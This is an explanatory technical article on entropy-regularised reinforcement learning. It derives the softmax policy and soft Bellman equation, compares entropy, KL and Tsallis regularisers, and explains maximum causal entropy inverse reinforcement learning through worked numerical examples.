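# Entropy-regularised objectives for agents, and whether they yield random or empowerment-seeking policies

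## What is an entropy-regularised objective?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, an agent usually tries only to collect as much reward as it can. An entropy-regularised objective adds a weighted entropy term to the reward or, in some proposals, consists of entropy alone. Entropy is the standard measure of unpredictability, and it may be applied to the agent's next action, the states it passes through, or its whole future path. Engineers use these objectives to make robots and game-playing programs explore more widely. Other researchers use them to predict decisions, and some propose them as a theory of why animals move around when nothing rewards them for it.

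An agent of this kind might behave randomly, or it might act with apparent purpose. It might also seek control over its future, by keeping its options open or acquiring power, since having many options could give it many ways to be unpredictable. Its behaviour depends on which entropy the objective contains, what baseline that entropy is measured against, and how far ahead the agent looks.

### Agents, policies and values

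The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) lists the parts of an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

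*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes a very small MDP called SimpleChain. It has five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4, and the agent starts on square 0. At each step the agent moves left or right (moving left on square 0 leaves it where it is). Each step on squares 0 to 3 gives a reward of −0.05, and the episode ends when the agent reaches square 4, so a sensible agent always moves right.

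A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. "Always go right" is a deterministic policy, and "toss a coin on every square" is a random one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of reward from that state onward. With γ = 0.9, square 0 has value −0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −0.17 under "always go right". Under a policy that never reaches the end, its value is −0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.50.

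### Shannon entropy

Suppose a choice has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair choice among four actions has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the most that four actions allow. If the agent takes one action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.94. If it always takes the same action, the entropy is zero. The logarithm makes independent choices add up, so two fair choices among four in a row have 2.77 nats.

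Many robots choose from a continuous range, such as the force on a joint. For these choices, entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum. A density can exceed 1, so the entropy can be negative.

### The standard objective

With the discount factor included, the objective in Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, is to find the policy that maximises

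J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward, and H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy's distribution over actions in that state. E is the average over the paths produced by the policy and the environment's randomness. The discount keeps the infinite sum finite.

The remaining symbol, α, is the temperature, which sets how much reward one nat of randomness is worth. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximisation. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α, whereas it would leave an ordinary agent's best policy unchanged. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen temperature can ruin performance, and their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), adjusts α during training to keep the average entropy near a target.

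The expected discounted total of reward plus weighted entropy from a state onward is that state's soft value. It obeys a recursion:

V(s) = α H(π(·|s)) + E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Entropy enters once for the present choice and again, through V(s′), for every choice that follows. The policy that maximises J is a softmax, a rule that gives better actions exponentially more probability.

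E. T. Jaynes argued in 1957 that someone with incomplete information should adopt the least committed probability distribution that fits it, meaning the one with the most entropy. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) credits Williams and Peng with introducing an entropy term into policy training, where it guards against settling too early on a poor policy. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended Jaynes's principle to agents that act step by step in an uncertain world. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) fitted several entropy-regularised algorithms into one framework. SAC followed a year later and became one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

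### Inside the return, or only in the training loss

Papers often speak of "entropy regularisation" without saying where the entropy goes, and the difference is large. Many algorithms train two components: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. In SAC the entropy is part of the return, the discounted total that the critic estimates. A state therefore has a higher value if the agent can expect to act randomly later on. In other algorithms the entropy appears only in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The critic then estimates plain reward, and the entropy term flattens the policy somewhat at the states the agent visits. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another common algorithm, usually has this second form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its loss as

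loss = policy loss + c_v × value loss − c_e × average of H(π(·|sₜ))

where c_v and c_e are fixed weights.

Yu and colleagues call entropy in the return an "entropy reward" and entropy that appears only in the policy update an "entropy cost". An entropy reward can favour one action over another, because some actions lead to states with more future randomness than others. An entropy cost applies to the current state and is the same whichever action the agent takes. An entropy term therefore has to be in the return to give an agent a reason to move towards states where it will have more choice.

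SimpleChain shows how much this can matter. In the version that Yu and colleagues trained on, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upward count as moving right. A uniform distribution over the whole range has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. At α = 0.2 this adds 0.14 a step, which exceeds the step penalty of 0.05, so the agent gains about 0.09 for every step the episode continues. It still gains if it always goes left, because a uniform distribution over the leftward numbers has an entropy of ln 1.8 = 0.59, which adds 0.12 a step. Always going right confines its choices to an interval 0.2 wide, where the entropy is at most ln 0.2 = −1.61, so the agent does better under this objective by not finishing the task.

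Training confirmed this. With α fixed and entropy in the return, the agent made almost no progress towards finishing. It learned the task well when Yu and colleagues removed entropy from the return but kept it in the policy update, and also when they kept the entropy reward but subtracted its running average. With automatic tuning of α, ordinary SAC eventually learned the task too, but more slowly.

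Larger experiments give mixed results on whether including entropy in the return helps. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) reports that removing entropy from the critic of a SAC variant for discrete actions, while keeping it in the actor, substantially improved performance across 20 Atari games. On simulated robots, *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a version of PPO with entropy in the return did as well as the versions with a bonus in the loss, or possibly better. It also reports that variants with the same parameters could behave completely differently during learning. An experiment with "an entropy bonus" is therefore weak evidence about the standard objective unless we know where the bonus was added.

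### Variants of the entropy term

The H in the standard objective measures only the entropy of the agent's choice of action. Other objectives replace H with a different quantity, and three imaginary control panels help to tell these quantities apart. Panel A has four buttons that open four different doors. Panel B has four buttons that all open the same door. Panel C has one button, which opens one of four doors at random. The agent presses every available button equally often and walks through whichever door opens.

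KL regularisation starts from a default policy π₀ and penalises departures from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, subtract this divergence, times a temperature, from the reward at each step. They note that a uniform default reproduces the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. But the constant is the logarithm of the number of available actions, so it is the same everywhere only if every state offers equally many. Where the number varies, the penalty cancels the advantage of having many actions, as Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, point out. The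 best possible score on panel A is then zero, the same as on a panel with one button. A lopsided default goes further and makes randomness costly: if the default presses one button 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, a fair choice among the four incurs a penalty of 0.43 nats.

The environment can be random too. The entropy of state transitions, H(S′|s, a), is the uncertainty about the next state that remains after the agent acts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues combine it with action entropy in their maximum occupancy principle (MOP), which uses no external reward. A MOP agent maximises the discounted sum of α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, a), where H(A|s) is another notation for action entropy and β is a second weight. With both weights at 1, no discount and a fixed number of steps, this sum is the entropy of the agent's whole path, because the entropy of a sequence is the sum of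 the entropies of its items, each given the items before it (the chain rule).

Path entropy differs from the entropy of the states visited, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the state space. Hazan and colleagues gave an early algorithm for maximising state entropy in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), and Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues pursue the long-run version, uniform coverage of all states, in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026). Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues compare the two objectives in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) and find that a policy with maximal path entropy generally covers the states less evenly than one that maximises state entropy. For example, an agent on a long row of squares takes the most unpredictable path if it tosses a coin on every square to choose its direction, but it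 is then slow to move away from its starting point. The problem is worse for robots. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), the dynamics of a constrained or poorly controllable body can turn very diverse actions into highly correlated movements.

Mutual information asks how much one variable reveals about another. Between an action and its outcome it is

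I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

or the uncertainty about the outcome that disappears when one learns the action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads it as a reward for variety and controllability together. Empowerment is the largest value it can reach when the agent is free to choose how often it uses each action.

For one press of a button, in nats, the panels score as follows.

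| Quantity in the objective | What it rewards | Panel A: four buttons, four doors | Panel B: four buttons, one door | Panel C: one button, random door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | An unpredictable choice of action | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Minus the KL divergence from a uniform default | Staying close to the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of state transitions | Outcomes that remain uncertain after the action | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
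| Entropy of the states visited | Even coverage of the states | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Entropy of whole paths | Unpredictability from either source | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Mutual information between action and outcome | Varied outcomes that depend on the action | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives a different result. Only mutual information singles out panel A, where the agent's actions affect what happens. Action entropy scores useless buttons as highly as useful ones, and the entropy of the states visited is the same whether the agent chooses a door or is thrown through it.

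### Two meanings of "causal entropy"

The phrase "causal entropy" has two unrelated technical meanings in this literature. The older of them is the one in Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper, which takes it from earlier work in information theory by Kramer. It is a sum over time of the entropy of each action, given only the states and actions so far:

H(Aᵀ‖Sᵀ) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

"Causal" means that the information to the right of the conditioning bar excludes the future. When the policy depends only on the present state, each term reduces to ordinary action entropy, so *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) can call the entropy part of the standard objective "discounted causal entropy".

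The other meaning is from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define the causal path entropy of a system's present state x(0) as

S_c = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the integral runs over every path x(t) the system might follow up to a time horizon τ. "Causal" here means that each path is a consequence of the present state. There is no policy in the formula. Wissner-Gross and Freer postulate a force that pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy, and that force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. SimpleChain is deterministic as well, since every move has a certain result, yet an agent that tosses a coin on each square has a causal entropy in Ziebart's sense of 0.69 nats a step.

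"Causal entropy" has another meaning in statistics. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines it as the average uncertainty left in one variable after an intervention on another.

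## Why is the best policy random?

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. A policy that mixes actions earns the weighted average Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a), which cannot exceed the highest Q(s, a) in that state. The agent can therefore always choose an action with the highest Q and lose nothing. According to Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only highest-value actions in every state. If two actions tie for the highest value, any mixture of them is as good as either one alone.

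This holds when the agent can observe the full state, as *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) notes. An agent that cannot tell two situations apart may do better by randomising. When the objective includes an entropy term, the optimal policy is random even for an agent that observes the full state, and it has an exact formula.

### Deriving the softmax policy

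Take one state s and treat the action values as known for the moment. They are now soft values, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], so they already count the entropy of later choices. The agent has to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − α Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

and the probabilities must sum to 1. The standard way to handle such a constraint, which *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (2023) applies to this problem, is a Lagrange multiplier. It is an extra unknown, λ, that acts as a price on probability:

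L = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − α Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) − λ ( Σₐ π(a|s) − 1 )

At the maximum, a small change in any one probability makes no difference to L, so the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) − α − λ = 0

Solving for the probability gives

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a)/α ) × exp( −1 − λ/α )

The second factor is the same for every action. Its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1, which fixes it, and the result is the softmax policy:

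π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a)/α ) / Σ_b exp( Q(s, b)/α )

The calculation did not include the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) repeats the calculation with a multiplier for each of these constraints and finds that every multiplier is zero, because the exponential is always positive. The objective is strictly concave (it curves downward in every direction), so this solution is the only maximum.

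To find the soft value, take logarithms of the softmax and put the result back into the objective. Everything except the normalising sum cancels:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/α )

This function is usually called log-sum-exp, and it behaves like a smoothed maximum. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) bounds V(s) between the highest Q(s, a) and that value plus α ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

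The two formulas together give an equation that explains the randomness better than either does alone:

Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) = V(s) for every action a

The term −α ln π(a|s) is a bonus that grows as the action becomes less likely. At the optimum, the agent takes worse actions just rarely enough that value plus bonus is equal for every action, so it gains nothing by shifting probability from one to another. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this equality to sequences of actions and built a learning algorithm on it. They also point out that, with the action values held fixed, any other policy falls short of V(s) by α times its KL divergence from the softmax.

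### Two actions worth 1 and 0

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The softmax gives the better action a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1/α)).

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 7.44 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 1.000005 |

At α = 10 the agent chooses almost evenly between the two actions, and most of its soft value comes from entropy. At α = 0.1 it takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. At α = 1 the equality above holds because the better action is worth 1 − ln 0.731 = 1.31 with its rarity bonus, and the worse one is worth 0 − ln 0.269 = 1.31. An agent that always took the better action would score 1.

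The policy depends only on the differences between the actions' soft values, measured in units of the temperature α. Raising one action's value by α while the others stay fixed multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the policy unchanged, and two actions with equal values receive equal probability.

The best policy gives every available action a nonzero probability. If an agent always takes one action, shifting a small probability ε to a worse action lowers the expected value by ε times the difference in value, but raises the entropy by roughly ε ln(1/ε). The factor ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, so a small enough shift always improves the objective, however bad the other action is.

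In practice, we may still never see the agent take a bad action. Whether it is nearly deterministic depends on how many alternatives it has and how bad they are. If the agent at α = 0.1 has 10,000 useless actions instead of one, each is still e¹⁰ (about 22,026) times less likely than the good action, but the agent takes one of them 31 per cent of the time. One action dominates only if its value exceeds that of its competitors by well over α times the logarithm of their number.

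### The soft Bellman equation

The derivation took the action values as given, although they depend on how the agent behaves later. Substituting the definition of Q into the log-sum-exp removes this gap and gives the soft Bellman equation, which the optimal soft values must satisfy in all states at once:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( ( r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ) / α )

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) prove in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the equation has exactly one solution and that the softmax built from this solution is the unique optimal policy. In the proof, applying the right-hand side of the equation to any guess at the values produces a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the new ones differ by at most γd, so repeating this step makes every starting guess converge to the same solution.

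In each state, the log-sum-exp is at least as large as the one-step score of any policy computed from the same guess of the values, and raising a guess never lowers the next one. Repeating the softmax update therefore converges to values at least as high as those of any fixed policy, which establishes optimality. The optimal policy is also unique, whereas an ordinary MDP can have many.

SimpleChain, the row of five squares, illustrates the equation. Suppose the agent can only move left or right, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.05 per step. At α = 0.01, the optimal policy moves right with probability 0.96 on square 0 and more than 0.998 on the next three squares. The agent is most likely to move left on square 0 because doing so there only wastes a step, while on the other squares it also takes the agent back a square.

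At α = 0.1, the agent now avoids the exit, and does so more strongly the closer it gets. Its probabilities of moving right on squares 0 to 3 are 0.48, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.23. A fair coin toss is now worth 0.069, which is more than the penalty for a step.

Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, uses the softmax formula without planning in this way. The agent computes ordinary action values, then chooses randomly among actions with a softmax over those values. Haarnoja and colleagues stress in their 2017 paper that this, unlike including entropy in the return, does not steer the agent towards later randomness. On square 3 at α = 0.1, a softmax over the ordinary optimal values moves right with probability 0.70, against 0.23 for the soft-optimal policy. A softmax in an agent's code is therefore not enough to identify what the agent is maximising.

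### How much reward does the randomness cost?

The soft-optimal policy gives up some reward in exchange for entropy. A short argument limits the amount. Let v* be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can reach. The policy that reaches it scores at least v* on the regularised objective too, since the entropy of a choice among finitely many actions is never negative. The softmax policy scores at least as high as that. At most α ln|A| of its score at each step comes from entropy, which adds up to α ln|A| / (1 − γ) over all steps, and the rest must be reward. Hence

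reward lost ≤ α ln|A| / (1 − γ)

Geist and colleagues prove a general version, in which the range between the regulariser's smallest and largest values replaces α ln|A|.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, with γ = 0.99, so that a perfect agent collects a discounted total of 100. At α = 0.1 the bound is 6.9, so the agent collects at least 93 per cent of the achievable reward. At α = 1 the bound is 69, and at α = 10 it is 693, which exceeds the total reward and so guarantees nothing. A longer horizon also loosens the guarantee, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten.

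The actual losses are smaller than the bound. They are 47.5 at α = 10, 26.9 at α = 1 and 0.0045 at α = 0.1, the last about 1,500 times below the bound. With two actions, the agent loses little from a wrong choice when the actions are nearly equal in value, and it rarely chooses wrongly when they are far apart. The expected loss per choice is largest when the gap is about 1.28α, where it is 0.28α, against a bound of 0.69α.

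Müller and Cayci show that the loss also falls rapidly at low temperature in any finite MDP where every state can occur. It shrinks like exp(−Δ/α), up to a factor that changes much more slowly, where Δ is the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best one in its state. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so the rate cannot be improved. In the two-action example, Δ = 1, and halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss per choice from about 5 in 100,000 to 2 in a billion, while the simple bound only halves.

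However, Δ depends on the problem. If some action is just 0.001 worse than the best, the exponential fall begins only when α is well below 0.001. By then, the remaining loss from that action is tiny.

### What happens as the temperature goes to zero?

As α falls to zero, the log-sum-exp becomes a maximum, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. With finitely many actions, the probability of every non-optimal action goes to zero. If each state has a single best action, the policy converges to the deterministic policy that takes it.

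Two actions that tie on reward can still have different soft values, because one may lead to more random choices later. Suppose that actions A and B earn the same total reward, but only one action is optimal at every step after A, while two optimal actions tie at every step after B. With γ = 0.9, the later random choices make B's soft value higher by about α × 0.9 × ln 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.24α. This advantage vanishes as the temperature α goes to zero, but the softmax divides it by α, so the odds in favour of B approach e^6.24, or about 512 to 1.

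The limit is therefore a particular optimal policy. When the regulariser is plain entropy, Müller and Cayci identify it as the policy with the most discounted entropy over the whole future, among all reward-optimal policies. The regulariser therefore still determines which of the equally good policies is chosen in the limit as its weight goes to zero.

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the effect in an MDP with three states and two actions. Both actions are optimal in one state, but as they lowered the temperature, the learned policy came to choose only one of them. As a remedy, they propose computing the action values at a much lower temperature than the one used for acting. If the agent in the example above acts at α = 0.01 but uses values computed at 0.0001, B's advantage divided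 by the acting temperature is only 0.06, and the odds are 1.06 to 1. In the limit, this method splits the probability evenly among all optimal actions.

With continuous actions, the expected reward can stay below the optimum even as the temperature approaches zero. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for exactly ½ and nothing for any other number. At every positive temperature, the optimal policy is a spread-out density that picks exactly ½ with probability zero, so the expected reward is zero however low the temperature. An agent without the entropy term would pick ½ and earn 1. This does not happen when the action values vary continuously, since numbers near ½ would then be almost as good.

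The bound on lost reward also relies on a finite set of actions. *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) notes that the KL divergence from a uniform default policy is at most ln|A| with finitely many actions but has no upper limit in general action spaces.

### Other regularisers give other kinds of randomness

The softmax comes specifically from Shannon entropy. Geist and colleagues' theory allows any strongly convex penalty, roughly one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The optimal policy is still unique and the same kind of Bellman equation still holds, but the policy can look quite different from a softmax.

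For KL regularisation, the Lagrange calculation goes through with ln( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) in place of ln π(a|s), where π₀ is the default policy. The solution is

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/α ) / Σ_b π₀(b|s) exp( Q(s, b)/α )

The agent starts from the default policy and shifts probability towards better actions. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the default takes the better one 10 per cent of the time. The optimal policy takes the better action with probability 0.11 at temperature α = 10, 0.23 at α = 1 and 0.9996 at α = 0.1. As the temperature rises, the policy approaches the default, which need not be random. If the default is deterministic, so is the optimal policy at every positive temperature, because an action with zero probability under the default keeps zero probability.

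A good default also reduces the reward lost to regularisation. Müller and Cayci bound this loss by α times the discounted KL divergence of an optimal policy from the default, which is small if the default is nearly optimal. *A Note on Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Šiška and Zhang, 2026) uses the same tilted form for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum.

Neu and colleagues also derive the tilted policy, but for agents that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted total. They optimise over the long-run share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Ordinary reward maximisation is then a linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and the regulariser adds a convex penalty to the objective. If the penalty is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the default policy, averaged over the states visited,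 the optimal policy is the tilted default and the values obey a regularised Bellman equation.

They compare this with a penalty on the joint distribution of states and actions. The exponential tilt then applies to how often each state-action pair occurs, so the penalty affects where the agent spends its time as well as what it does there.

Tsallis entropy changes the result most. In the version that Geist and colleagues discuss, it is ½(1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²), which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for a uniform one, like Shannon entropy. Setting the derivative to zero now gives a straight line instead of an exponential:

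π(a|s) = max( 0, ( Q(s, a) − λ ) / α )

where λ again takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. The name of this rule is sparsemax, because it can leave many actions with no probability at all. Moving a small probability ε to an unused action raises Tsallis entropy by only about ε, without the factor ln(1/ε) that makes such a move worthwhile under Shannon entropy. If the unused action is worse by more than α, the move loses. In the two-action example, the better action gets 0.55 at α = 10 and exactly 1 at α = 1 or below.

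The next table compares the regularisers at α = 1 for three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0. For KL regularisation, the default policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Regulariser | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence from the default | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Tsallis entropy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

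The Tsallis agent still randomises between the two good actions, but it never takes the bad one. Tsallis entropy never exceeds ½, however many actions there are, so the general bound of Geist and colleagues limits the lost reward to α / (2(1 − γ)). With 1,000 actions, the limit for Shannon entropy is almost 14 times as large at the same α.

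## What does "causal" add to maximum entropy?

The softmax policy follows from a known reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher instead observes an agent's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Brian Ziebart developed the principle of maximum causal entropy for this task. The principle leads to the same soft Bellman equation, but here the entropy measures the researcher's uncertainty about the agent.

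### Matching what people do on average

Inverse reinforcement learning has too many solutions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. They describe each action by a list of features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(s, a). If a model's average feature totals equal a driver's, the two have the same expected reward, whatever the true weights θ are.

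Many policies can match the same averages, including absurd ones. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could reproduce both totals by driving in circles on one trip and avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

Ziebart's principle selects the policy with the greatest causal entropy among all those that reproduce the observed averages. Causal entropy is the summed entropy of each action, given only what the agent has seen by then. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the principle and describes its result as the "least biased explanation of the data".

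The soft Bellman equation comes out of the constraints. Let F be the feature totals along a path, E[F] their average under the model and F̃ their average in the data. With a Lagrange multiplier for each feature, the problem becomes to maximise

H(Aᵀ‖Sᵀ) + θ·( E[F] − F̃ )

The policy has no effect on θ·F̃, so the remaining objective is the expected total of θ·f(s, a) plus action entropy. This is the standard objective with reward θ·f(s, a) and a temperature of 1, and the multipliers are the weights of the reward function. The researcher doesn't have to choose a temperature, because larger weights make the policy less random. The solution is the softmax policy, and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation (here for a fixed number of steps, without discounting). Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the full derivation, including the discounted case, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse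 Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a driver has two routes and takes the interstate on 73 per cent of trips. If "uses the interstate" is the only feature, its weight is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In larger problems the researcher guesses the weights, solves for the policy and compares the policy's feature averages with the observed ones. The researcher then raises the weight of any feature whose average is too low and repeats the process. This procedure also finds the weights that make the observed actions most probable, so it is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit.

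Ziebart and colleagues justified the principle in 2010 by showing that the softmax policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss as a prediction of the agent's actions. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the actions the agent took. Under the softmax, the loss on one action is V(s) − Q(s, a). When we add these losses along a path, the values of the intermediate states cancel on average and leave V(s₀) − θ·E[F], where s₀ is the starting state. The softmax's expected loss is therefore the same for every behaviour that has the observed averages. Any other prediction would have a higher expected loss if the agent happened to follow the softmax policy, so its worst-case loss is larger.

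### A gamble in which the agent picks its luck

Path entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. In a deterministic environment the transition entropy is zero, so maximising either path or causal entropy gives the same result. In a random environment, path entropy also rewards the agent for uncertainty it does not control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy" and notes that removing it stops a learned policy from heading for the most random parts of the environment.

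An agent can refuse a bet and receive 0, or accept it and either win 2 or lose 10 on the toss of a fair coin. Accepting yields −4 on average. At a temperature of 1, an agent that maximises reward plus causal entropy accepts with probability e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 1.8 per cent. If the objective contains path entropy instead, the coin toss adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the score of accepting, and the probability rises to 3.5 per cent.

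A much larger error appears if we choose a distribution over complete paths and then derive the policy from it. The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues used this method as an approximation for random environments, assuming that the randomness had only a limited effect on behaviour. The method weights each path by the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the probability of its transitions. In the gamble, refusing has a weight of 1, accepting and winning has ½e² = 3.69, and accepting and losing has ½e⁻¹⁰ = 0.00002. Normalising these weights gives "accept and win" a probability of 79 per cent. No policy can achieve this, since the agent wins the coin toss only half the time.

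| What the model maximises | Score of accepting (refusing scores 0) | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | −4 | 0 |
| Reward plus causal entropy | −4 | 0.018 |
| Reward plus path entropy, with the true odds | −3.31 | 0.035 |
| The weighting of complete paths | 1.31 | 0.787 |

The score of 1.31 is almost exactly the 2 for securing a win minus a penalty of 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) describe such an agent as incurring a penalty equal to the logarithm of an outcome's probability in order to ignore the true randomness. In general, the weighting replaces the average E[V(s′)] in the Bellman equation with ln E[exp V(s′)], which the best outcomes dominate.

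The path version gives losing almost no weight, so the size of the loss hardly affects its choice. If we raise the loss from 10 to 1,000, the path version still accepts 79 per cent of the time, while the causal version practically never does. Lowering the temperature to α = 0.1 makes the path version accept almost every time, because its score for accepting approaches the value of the best outcome as the temperature falls.

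Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. One route always reaches a goal worth 1 but takes an extra step. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. With strong enough discounting, the path version favours the shortcut.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the two versions on a simulated game in which three agents chase or evade one another on a four-by-four grid and some attempted moves fail at random. In six settings, the causal version consistently predicted the agents' moves better than the version with optimistic path values.

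### The same optimism in control as inference

A separate line of work treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) traces versions of the idea to Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart. Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r(s, a)). The rewards must be zero or negative so that the probability doesn't exceed 1. We then suppose that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent took.

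Applying this to the gamble means subtracting 2 from every payoff, so that winning gives 0, refusing −2 and losing −12. The variable is then true with probability 1 after a win, 0.135 after a refusal and 0.000006 after a loss. Accepting is therefore "optimal" about half the time, and refusing 13.5 per cent of the time. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives accepting a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.135), or 79 per cent, as before.

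The calculation correctly infers what an agent probably did, given that things went well. It is a poor guide to action, because if we know that things went well, we also know how the coin landed. Similarly, the fact that most overnight millionaires may have bought a lottery ticket is not a reason to buy one.

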